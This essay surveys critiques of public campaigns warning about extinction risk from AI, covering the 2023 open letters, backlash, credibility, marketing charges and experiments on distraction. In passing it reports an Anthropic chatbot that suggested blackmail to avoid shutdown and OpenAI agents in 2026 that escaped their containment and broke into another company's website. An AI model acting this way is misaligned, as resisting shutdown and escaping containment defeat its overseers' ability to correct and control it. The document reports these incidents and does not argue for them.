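# Critiques of narrative change as a strategy for AI safety

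## What a narrative-change strategy is, and how it could fail

A narrative-change strategy is a planned effort to change policy by changing the stories and assumptions through which the public understands an issue. In the Commons Library's *The role of narrative change in influencing policy*, Brett Davidson gives the example of campaigners for same-sex marriage in the United States, who stopped arguing about rights and talked about love instead. Since about 2023, several organisations in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, have also pursued such a strategy. They want the public to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is dangerous and close, and that building it is a choice. Definitions of AGI vary; here it means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. These groups are chiefly concerned about existential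 risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Critics, many of them inside the field, reply that such campaigns may achieve nothing or make matters worse.

The word "narrative" can refer to what people say in public or to how they think. EdRedesign (2024), an education group at Harvard, defines narrative change as a change in which narratives circulate in public discourse or how often people use them. The Packard Foundation (2025), an American philanthropy, separates these narratives in discourse from narratives in mind, which are how people think and make sense of the world. The difference affects what a campaign can claim to have changed. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports on ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. All the videos on the group's own YouTube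 channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. That is a large change in discourse, but it is not yet evidence that anyone thinks differently.

### The causal chain

Five steps lead from a campaign to a law, and the strategy works only if all of them hold:

1. Message: an organisation publishes a video, a book or an open letter, and people notice it.
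2. Belief: some of those people change what they think about AI.
3. Salience: they give the issue more weight compared with others, which is a different matter from what they think about it.
4. Pressure: they make policymakers feel that weight, through votes, letters, protests or answers to pollsters.
5. Policy: policymakers adopt and enforce the measures that the campaigners wanted.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, sets out much of this chain in its communications strategy of May 2024. It aims to convince major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Its main audience is policymakers and their staff, but it also addresses the public, because elected officials want to please their constituents: "the more the general public calls for regulation, the more likely that regulation becomes." *From Catastrophic to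 Concrete* (2025) covers the middle steps, arguing that mobilised citizens raise the political salience of AI and so create "policy demand". Its test of messages on 1,063 respondents provides evidence about the early steps, but it does not measure whether salience leads to regulation, as it argues.

Political science gives the chain some support. Davidson draws on punctuated equilibrium theory, according to which policy usually changes in small increments and occasionally in a large upheaval. An upheaval requires three things: the issue becomes more salient, people come to define it differently, and new actors enter the debate. But the theory doesn't imply that the new actors will be allies. Davidson himself cites *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court's abortion ruling, which shocked conservatives into a long campaign to undo it.

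### From the inside game to the outside game

Until 2023, people working on AI safety relied mainly on the "inside game" of expert advice, jobs in government and laboratories, and private lobbying. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that for about a decade rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade leading institutions that existential risk deserved their attention, and the people trained with this money found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Among the exceptions was the Existential Risk Observatory, whose founder writes in *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* that the group has tried to inform the public since 2021.

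Insider work had results. Alys Key, in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), lists President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. She also calls these successes fragile, because the Trump administration rescinded the order and European lawmakers have delayed and slimmed down parts of the Act. It is hard to say how much the insiders achieved alone. In the 2026 essay *The invisible side of AI governance*, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) defends insider work but concedes that outside pressure may have given insiders their opportunities.

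The outside game seeks influence through public opinion, media, protest and elections. Some groups turned to it because they had lost faith in the alternatives. MIRI had spent most of its 24 years on technical research but concluded that this research was going far too slowly to prevent disaster. It began to move into communications and governance in 2023, when two open letters brought extinction from AI into the news. Others distrusted the companies that insiders work with. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AGI development, told Transformer that the field should not let industry "set the narrative". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, sees a risk that many in AI safety are too cosy with the companies to propose anything that would hurt them much.

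MIRI objected to compromise as such. It expects ordinary political bargaining to weaken any law until it no longer protects anyone, so it wants policymakers who understand the danger and will not bargain. Several people advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic and to hoard status and credibility. MIRI declined, answering that many organisations already take the pragmatic approach, that audiences are numb to politics as usual, and that a diluted message cannot motivate measures as drastic as a shutdown.

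### Failure

The objections fall into three groups, according to the step at which the strategy would fail. The simplest objection is that campaigns have no effect, or an unintended one. People may ignore the message, believe it but still care more about rents and hospitals, or care about it but demand something other than what the campaigners want. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Insiders have long feared that such everyday concerns would push existential risk out of legislation altogether, but Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that these concerns may be what gets it included.

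The strategy can also fail at the last step, when public concern has to become law. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) asks why legislation does not match public concern, and why drafted bills soften or stall. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement cannot change its demands as fast as the technology changes. If these critics are right, more persuasion is the wrong remedy. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests treating political interest as fixed and designing measures that reduce AI risk while serving goals governments already have.

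The best evidence of failure would be a randomised experiment in which people who saw the message ended up no different from people who did not, or differed for only a week. If polls showed worry about AI rising while its rank among voters' priorities stayed the same, the strategy would be failing at the step from belief to salience. Evidence of success would be a lasting difference between the two experimental groups, followed by legislators who act on the specific demand and can point to constituents who made it. A rise in public concern would not be enough, because events also raise concern. The CeSIA co-founder thinks two events of 2026, the appearance of Anthropic's Mythos model and a dispute involving the US Department of War, did more to alert people than any open letter. The lack of a visible effect would not prove failure either, because the effects of a single campaign cannot always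 be traced, as the Stanford Social Innovation Review cautions.

### Backlash

Backlash is opposition that a campaign itself causes. It does damage mainly at the stage where public pressure is meant to change policy, because policymakers who hear from alarmed citizens now also hear from their opponents. One form is counter-mobilisation, in which opponents organise and raise money. Super PACs (US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates) already attack the AI safety community as "doomers", an unfriendly label for people who think AI may cause human extinction. Another form is party polarisation, a widening gap between the views of different parties' supporters. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money flowing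 to the opposing camps has polarised the field, so that policymakers treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist.

Warnings about AI can also backfire by speeding up the race to build it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that warnings of extinction portray AI systems as all-powerful and so feed the idea that the United States must build them before China does. It calls this a Streisand effect, after cases in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. In this scenario, people accept the part of the message about AI's immense power, but conclude that their own side should have it first.

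Every objection in this family depends on what would have happened otherwise. Opponents' spending after a campaign is weak evidence that the campaign provoked them, since companies with billions at stake would probably have fought any costly rule, including one that insiders had won quietly. The evidence would be stronger if opponents had been indifferent until the campaign began, or if a gap between the parties had opened only once the campaign became prominent. The objection is weaker if the same opposition appears in places or on bills that no public campaign touched. The same test applies to AI Now's claim. AI Now cites US export controls as a product of the arms-race logic, but officials had military reasons for those controls in any case.

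Critics who say that a campaign will fail and also that it will provoke a backlash are making claims that are hard to combine, because a campaign that nobody notices gives opponents little to organise against. Both claims can be true, since lobbyists watch campaigns more closely than voters do, but the critic then needs to explain why the message reached lobbyists and not voters.

### Lost credibility

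The remaining group of critiques concerns the messenger. If people stop trusting those who warn them, the message no longer changes what they believe, and the strategy also fails at its last step because officials stop asking for advice. The loss of trust can then harm the inside game, which depends on trust more than the outside game does.

The public may tire of warnings that do not come true, and researchers may object to overstatement. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that the whole species is in imminent danger. The newspaper also describes a video by Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder",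 a detail he had found deep in the research paper, and the video drew 10 million views. A researcher who sees that title may well think less of the field, an effect that view counts do not measure.

The risk with policymakers depends on how many there are. The CeSIA co-founder uses the term "the bazooka" for a meeting in which the visitor delivers an urgent message regardless of what the host needs. This may be acceptable in a parliament with hundreds of members, but it can ruin the relationship in a government where only three or four people matter and all know one another. *The invisible side of AI governance* recommends being useful first and raising the larger worry once there is trust. Insiders can also lose trust. A commenter on the essay pointed out that private work gets no public criticism, so a poor adviser may end access for everyone without anyone outside finding out.

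If this objection is right, experts who campaign will be trusted less than comparable experts who don't, and officials will turn to other advisers after a blunt campaign. Evidence against it would be that trust holds steady, or that officials who had kept their distance come back. MIRI expects roughly the second outcome. It accepts that officials may discount or disinvite it in the short term, but thinks that a reputation for straight talk will outlast this.

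### Why one group's error can harm the rest

A failed novel wastes some of its author's time, but in what 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* calls "fragile fields", one actor's mistake can set back everyone working on the problem. AI safety seems to be at least partly such a field, because its opponents call the whole community "doomers" without distinguishing between organisations.

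A harmful campaign is more likely to go ahead when more groups are able to launch it, even if every group is careful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that N groups are considering the same campaign, that all of them want only the common good, that any one of them can launch it alone, and that it would do harm. Each group judges the campaign independently and has a probability p of mistakenly finding it useful. The chance that no group errs is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten groups and a 10% chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

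The formula assumes that errors are independent. Groups that read the same essays and take money from the same donors will tend to err together. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of a launch would fall back to 10%, but all ten would then launch at once. The model also treats a launch as all or nothing. That fits one of the paper's examples, the grazier Thomas Austin, who started a rabbit plague in Australia by importing a dozen or two rabbits in 1859. It fits campaigns less well, because a small group can misjudge badly and still reach almost nobody.

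Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which a group in this position should be less willing to act alone. It can share its reasoning with the others, discount its own estimate because the group most eager to act is probably too eager, or defer to a majority vote. They admit that it is hard to decide who should vote. AI safety organisations might reject a pause campaign that most of the people affected would approve.

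The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If ten groups must all sign a joint statement that would do good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the statement fails about 65% of the time. The historical record also does not clearly support conformity. Bostrom and colleagues grant that dissidents and whistleblowers who acted alone have often done good, but they answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case against them on that concession.

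### The cost of silence

All these objections compare campaigning with not campaigning, but policymakers who hear nothing from campaigners still hear the AI companies' story. As the AI Now Institute describes it, companies say that AGI is always just over the horizon and that if one company does not build it, another will, which helps to attract investment and gives governments an excuse to wait. Delay is also risky for anyone who expects AGI within a few years, because they may never get to use the reputation they protected by waiting.

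The argument justifies saying something, but it doesn't show that the message should be about extinction. AI Now, which opposes the companies, thinks that talk of extinction helps them. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev identify another problem, which is in the message itself. They compared texts by MIRI, by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants unrestrained AI development, and by DAIR, an institute concerned with present harms. They conclude that all three narratives tend to present the path of the technology as already fixed. MIRI does ask for an "off switch", so it plainly thinks that people can still stop. But a campaign that persuades the public that AGI is close may also persuade it that AGI is inevitable, which would make it harder to believe that building it is a choice.

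## The open letters of 2023 and the charge of crying wolf

The public campaign about extinction from AI began in earnest with two short texts published about ten weeks apart in the spring of 2023. The first contained detailed demands, while the second was a single sentence with no specific demands.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. Governments would set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make developers liable for harm.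 The letter does not contain the word "extinction", but it includes the question of whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

By 5 May the Future of Life Institute's open letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, as well as Elon Musk and Nate Soares of MIRI. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that no executives of the major AI companies backed it. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), the institute admitted that some signatories did not fully agree with the text and that pranksters had added false names after the letter leaked.

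The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, followed on 30 May with a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, together with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but Meta's leaders did not, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* says the statement aims to create "common knowledge" that many experts take such risks seriously. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming eccentric.

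Governments reacted faster than laboratories did. The Future of Life Institute reported that in the week of the pause letter, the Center for AI & Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. It also reported that UNESCO used the letter that week to press member states on its ethical principles for AI. On the day of the second statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) noted in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that Downing Street had already invoked extinction risk and a White House strategy document had mentioned it, so the second statement cannot have caused either. President Biden's executive order came in October, but its timing alone doesn't show how much the letters influenced it.

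The pause letter failed in its central demand. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* records that companies went on accelerating and invested heavily in infrastructure, even as governments treated the issue with more urgency. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reported that OpenAI did pause some of its training, but this was more than three years after the letter, and the company cited its own safety concerns. The one-sentence statement had an easier aim and largely achieved it.

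### Crying wolf

Some of the earliest criticism came from people who shared the signatories' fears but thought the campaign might have succeeded too soon. If AI capable of causing extinction was still 20 years away, they argued, the public would meanwhile see AI's benefits and ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look a little silly, as the forecasts in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on resources and economic collapse, came to look to many people. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue would be embarrassed just as the danger became acute and campaigners needed them more than ever.

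How much credibility a quiet period costs depends on how large a danger the listener had in mind. The following numbers are purely illustrative. A listener starts at even odds between two possibilities: the warning is right, or there is no danger. If the warning is right, the chance of a disaster within the period is q. The period passes and nothing happens. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the listener's new belief that the warning is right:

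0.5 × (1 − q) / [0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × 1] = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

If the warning was of a 10% chance, belief falls from 50% to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. If the listener heard 90%, it falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

| Chance of disaster the listener heard, per period | Belief after one quiet period | Belief after two | Strength of evidence needed to return to even odds after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 45% | 1.1 |
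| 50% | 33% | 20% | 2 |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 10 |

The last column shows how strong new evidence of danger, such as an alarming incident, must be to return a listener to even odds. It gives the number of times likelier the evidence must be if the warning is right than if there is no danger. For someone who heard 10%, evidence that is only slightly likelier if the warning is right is enough. Someone who heard 90% needs evidence that is ten times as likely, and may dismiss an incident that ought to worry them.

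Neither text of 2023 contained a probability or a date, so readers had to supply their own. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the one-sentence statement and was then surprised by headlines announcing that AI could lead to extinction. He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of extinction at all. He had taken the statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, was worth taking seriously but no cause for panic. If a signatory could read it that way, newspaper readers could easily read it as more alarming than intended. A commenter on the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, thought the brevity unavoidable, since a longer text would have lost signatures.

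Precise numbers can mislead too. The 2023 essay *AI scares and changing public beliefs* considers a speaker who says that, given certain assumptions, humanity is doomed with 99% certainty. Most listeners will forget the assumptions, remember the 99%, and conclude that the speaker is crazy. The speaker then loses credibility before any quiet period begins.

The usual reply to the crying-wolf argument is that no period of AI development will really be quiet. Even if the most dangerous systems are decades away, AI will keep doing new and impressive things, and people will see that the subject deserved attention. Some of those who had raised the worry found this reply strong. In the same calculation, if visible progress is twice as likely when the warning is right as when there is no danger, seeing it raises the first listener's probability from 47% to about 64%. For the listener who heard 90%,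 it rises only from 9% to about 17%.

But progress may instead reassure people. If AI systems become more capable every year, millions of people find them useful and nobody sees a catastrophe, the public may take each improvement as a sign that the pessimists were wrong, and belief in their warnings would fall further. The disagreement is about what people infer from a powerful technology that has not yet hurt them badly, and the arithmetic can't resolve it. Ordinary harms will probably sustain some distrust, but distrust over jobs or misinformation may lead to restrictions on AI products without making the most advanced systems any safer.

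The calculation also leaves out a third possibility, that the danger is real but the speaker is a poor judge of timing. A listener who concludes this stops trusting the speaker but still fears AI. This would harm the signatories more than their cause, if someone else can take over the warning.

### Warnings as advertising

Critics who make the marketing objection say that when people who build AI warn about it, they are also boasting about what they have built. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, wrote in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served a marketing strategy for someone in the position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Los Angeles Times quoted him again when the second statement came out, alongside the writer Alex Kantrowitz, who suspected a link between the campaign and the executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper noted that social media companies had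 asked for rules in the past and so gained a say in how the laws were written.

This suspicion became more specific after Biden's executive order. In CMSWire's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, argued that only the largest companies may be able to afford to follow rules motivated by fear. He thought the campaigners might be helping those companies unintentionally. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, accused large companies of spreading the fear deliberately to avoid competing with open-source AI.

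The charge fits the May statement better than the pause letter. Most of the pause letter's prominent signatories were academics with no AI product to sell, and the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign it. Musk is an exception, because reports that he was backing a rival to ChatGPT appeared soon after the letter came out. The signatories of the May statement included the three executives with the most to gain from a reputation for building something immensely powerful.

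The objection returned in the autumn of 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone and insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, answered that a warning can be sincere and still sell. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to offer their shares to the public, at valuations of perhaps a trillion dollars. Investors expect such companies to own the most powerful technology in history, and a warning that the technology could end civilisation implies that it is that powerful. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls this "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour, who wrote the article, doesn't doubt the good faith of the people giving the warnings.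 He thinks they use the risk to justify carrying on, on the grounds that worse people will build the technology if conscientious people don't.

A more political version concerns who counts as an expert. A 2026 essay in the British magazine Prospect complains that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that enthusiasts and doomers alike proclaim the technology's awesome power to amazed interviewers. *AGI Hype*, an essay on an AI safety forum, examines the industry's incentives. If governments write their rules for AGI and AGI never arrives, companies can sell ordinary AI under few restrictions. If governments write rules for ordinary AI instead, they may limit the industry's power. The essay finds the effect on industry unclear if AGI does arrive, and concludes that a company that cares only about profit should prefer to talk about AGI. Its author grants that one cannot infer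 anyone's intentions from these incentives.

The most direct reply is that companies discourage their own staff from talking about the risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, points to interviews about existential risk that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, conducted with people from the laboratories. Most of those who speak in such interviews have already left. Current employees, he writes, face cultural pressure to keep quiet and sometimes lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. A company that wanted to spread fear as advertising would not discourage its staff from talking, and the most worried employees would not keep resigning in order to speak, as Hinton did when he left Google in 2023. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Coxon as claiming that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, public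 statements understate the fear inside the companies rather than exaggerate it, though outsiders have only his word for what people said in private.

The reply is weaker than it was before September 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view. Seymour thinks one of these endorsements had official approval. Anthropic tolerated such remarks shortly before a share sale, so it evidently did not expect them to ruin the sale.

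Resignations are good evidence about motive. They show that many of the people who give warnings make sacrifices to do so, and they make a coordinated advertising plan unlikely. They are weaker evidence about effect, and Serazio claims that the warnings help sales whether or not anyone intends it. None of these critics tests this by checking whether investors pay more, or customers buy more, after a frightening announcement. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. He describes others in which AI organises book clubs and writes children's fan letters. Companies that pay for airtime apparently do not think that talk of extinction sells subscriptions. He also calls AI deeply unpopular, which would be surprising if the warnings were successfully selling it to the public. If the warnings sell anything, the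 buyers are more likely to be investors than the public.

Executives' longer texts about the future also lean towards promise. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared 2024 essays by Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Both writers mention risks, but within an optimistic story in which AGI is bound to arrive and their own companies are indispensable. On this account, executives gain authority from being the ones who describe the future, whether they promise or warn. Barkett says his method cannot show whether the essays persuade readers.

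### Warnings that recruit builders

Some listeners accept that AI is enormously powerful but ignore the conclusion that people should not build it. One reader of *AGI Hype*, who believes that AGI is close and that development should stop, complained that policymakers and funders treat this conclusion as empty words.

The best evidence for the objection is the history of the leading laboratories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, was among the first to take the danger of superintelligent AI seriously. According to Alton's *The end is nigh*, he helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder, and Altman has called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, identifies that funder as the investor Peter Thiel and also credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's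 co-founders.

Fear of a rival also drove the founders of OpenAI. They started the company in 2015, after Google bought DeepMind, and according to Jacobin they gave fear of extinction as one of their reasons for competing. In February 2016 Musk wrote to his co-founders, in an email that OpenAI later published, that "the probability of DeepMind creating a deep mind increases every year". In an exchange before the launch, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, one of the organisers wanted to announce a billion dollars of funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending.

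This is stronger evidence than critics usually have, because it includes the founders' own words from the time. Its bearing on public campaigns is limited, though, because the people Yudkowsky influenced were a handful of investors and entrepreneurs who met him or read him years before the open letters. Hagey also notes that Yudkowsky began as a proponent of speeding up the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence takes off, so some of his early influence may have come from enthusiasm rather than warnings. The email about funding shows competitive fear, but it also shows that Google and Facebook were already spending heavily, so some kind of race would probably have happened without OpenAI. Defenders add that an industry led by people who at least worry about extinction may be better than one led by people who don't.

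There is little evidence that the letters themselves led people to build AI. Musk signed the pause letter and then backed a competitor, and two co-founders of his later company xAI signed the May statement, but this shows only that signing didn't stop people from building. By then ChatGPT had drawn investors' attention to the technology far more effectively than any open letter could.

The objection also applies to governments. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the pause letter, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that talk of imminent AGI made governments want AI so much that they took it by force and began to use unreliable systems in war. He adds that there may be a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when real AGI arrives, which repeats the first objection. Both effects could occur if they fall on different people, with generals believing too much and voters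 too little. But Marcus's account has the same gap as the AI Now Institute's similar claim about the race with China. Governments had other ways to learn that AI was useful in war, including the companies' own sales staff.

### The record up to the autumn of 2026

Repeated polls of public trust in the signatories would be the best evidence of whether the letters damaged their credibility. No such polls seem to exist, so the available evidence is indirect.

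Some researchers criticized the message. The day after the May statement, Barry O'Sullivan, a professor of AI, called the extinction narrative "irresponsible scaremongering", as Silicon Republic reported. Andrew Ng's *Existential Risk?* disputed the statement but described its signatories as scientists he really respects. Later, a contributor to an MIT Technology Review series on correcting AI hype wrote that it was "a weird time to be an AI doomer". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces that contributor's interviews with Hinton, Bengio, Russell and others, who were still worried.

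In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI worked together to break out of the environment meant to contain them, then broke into another company's website. Officials became more eager to consult signatories after these incidents. Soares told New York magazine's Intelligencer, in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, that he used to struggle for lawmakers' attention. In September, a meeting with one representative grew until about six had come through the room, asking how much time was left and what to do. Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* that month and called a risk of extinction above 10% within a decade "not unreasonable". The presenter replied "Wow", and Prospect complains that she believed him too readily. These are anecdotes about two prominent men, and politicians may consult someone in a panic without trusting him much, but they are hard to reconcile with a serious loss of credibility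 among the signatories.

The record also suggests that events can restore attention faster than it fades in quiet periods. That had happened on a smaller scale in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* names two former sceptics, including Marcus, who became more worried around that time. Earlier campaigning may prepare people to respond to such events. Mowshowitz says that Representative Greg Casar was ready to react to the incidents because a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares had already persuaded him.

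Some of the warnings of 2023 have held up better than others. The pause letter said that not even the creators of the newest systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. That claim is much harder to dismiss now that a group of agents has escaped its developer's containment. Ghaffary reports that by July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development, although in 2023 none of those companies' leaders had backed a pause. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* is more sceptical, arguing that the agents merely imitated hacker stories and that the victim had poor security. That may be a good reason not to attribute malice to the agents, but the letter's point about control does not require malice. The claim about extinction remains untested. Companies have trained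 many systems more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, and anyone who took the letter to predict one soon after that threshold has reason to feel misled.

Some people already use the earlier warnings against the later ones. Serazio opens his article by describing an AI panic that seems current, then reveals that it happened in 2023. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) lists past alarms about jobs, loss of control and extinction and concludes that "none of that has come to pass". He dismisses the warnings far more than the evidence allows. If a 10% risk over ten years is spread evenly, the chance of disaster in the first three and a half years is under 4%. A listener who thought such a warning was 50% likely to be right should still think it about 49% likely after three and a half years without a disaster.

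Three and a half years is too short to test the original worry, which was about decades. The warnings of 2026 put more credibility at risk because they come with numbers and dates. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. If the figure is taken as about 10%, a listener who began 50% confident in it would still be about 47% confident after a quiet decade. But Coxon's post, which was much more widely read, warned that AI "could kill us all" before the end of the decade and attributed that belief to AI's developers. A reader who starts at the same 50% but forgets the word "could" will be much closer to 9% if nothing has happened by 2030.

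## Experiments on messages about extinction from AI

Nobody can know what the public would have thought in 2023 without the open letters, but a randomised experiment comes closer to showing how messages about extinction affect opinion. Critics of these messages predict that they will draw attention away from more urgent harms, leave people indifferent or put them off.

### Distraction from present harms

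AI systems already discriminate, spread misinformation and replace some workers. The distraction objection comes from people who study these harms. They fear that, because attention is limited, a more dramatic story about extinction will take the headlines, research money and legislators' time. In a June 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, argued later that year that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislative attention.

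In one version of the distraction argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps. It offers a simpler explanation for the first: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. It also questions the second, because companies worry a good deal about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

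In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the narrower claim that reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks. A second group read about its immediate risks and a third about its benefits, while a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

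Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and the impact if they occurred. If messages about extinction distract people from present harms, those who read them should rate present harms lower than the control group does.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
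| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
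| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

Six of the seven results on immediate harms were increases, though only one of the six was statistically significant after the adjustment. The seventh was a fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance. If that result were reliable, it would support the critics, because it would mean people saw present harms as less serious after reading about extinction. But the fall did not reappear in June. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is compatible with only a small distraction effect. The June experiment was not an exact repeat, because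 participants rated every statement, whereas in May they rated one statement of each kind.

Even after reading about extinction, participants also continued to think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

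Participants in the experiments can rate every risk highly, but newspapers have limited space on the front page and legislatures have time for only a few bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The evidence about institutions is thin and mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Arvind Narayanan, one of the academics who disputed the one-sentence statement in 2023, wrote when the Zurich study appeared that he had been wrong about distraction, and that campaigners on present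 harms and campaigners on extinction had often benefited from each other's work.

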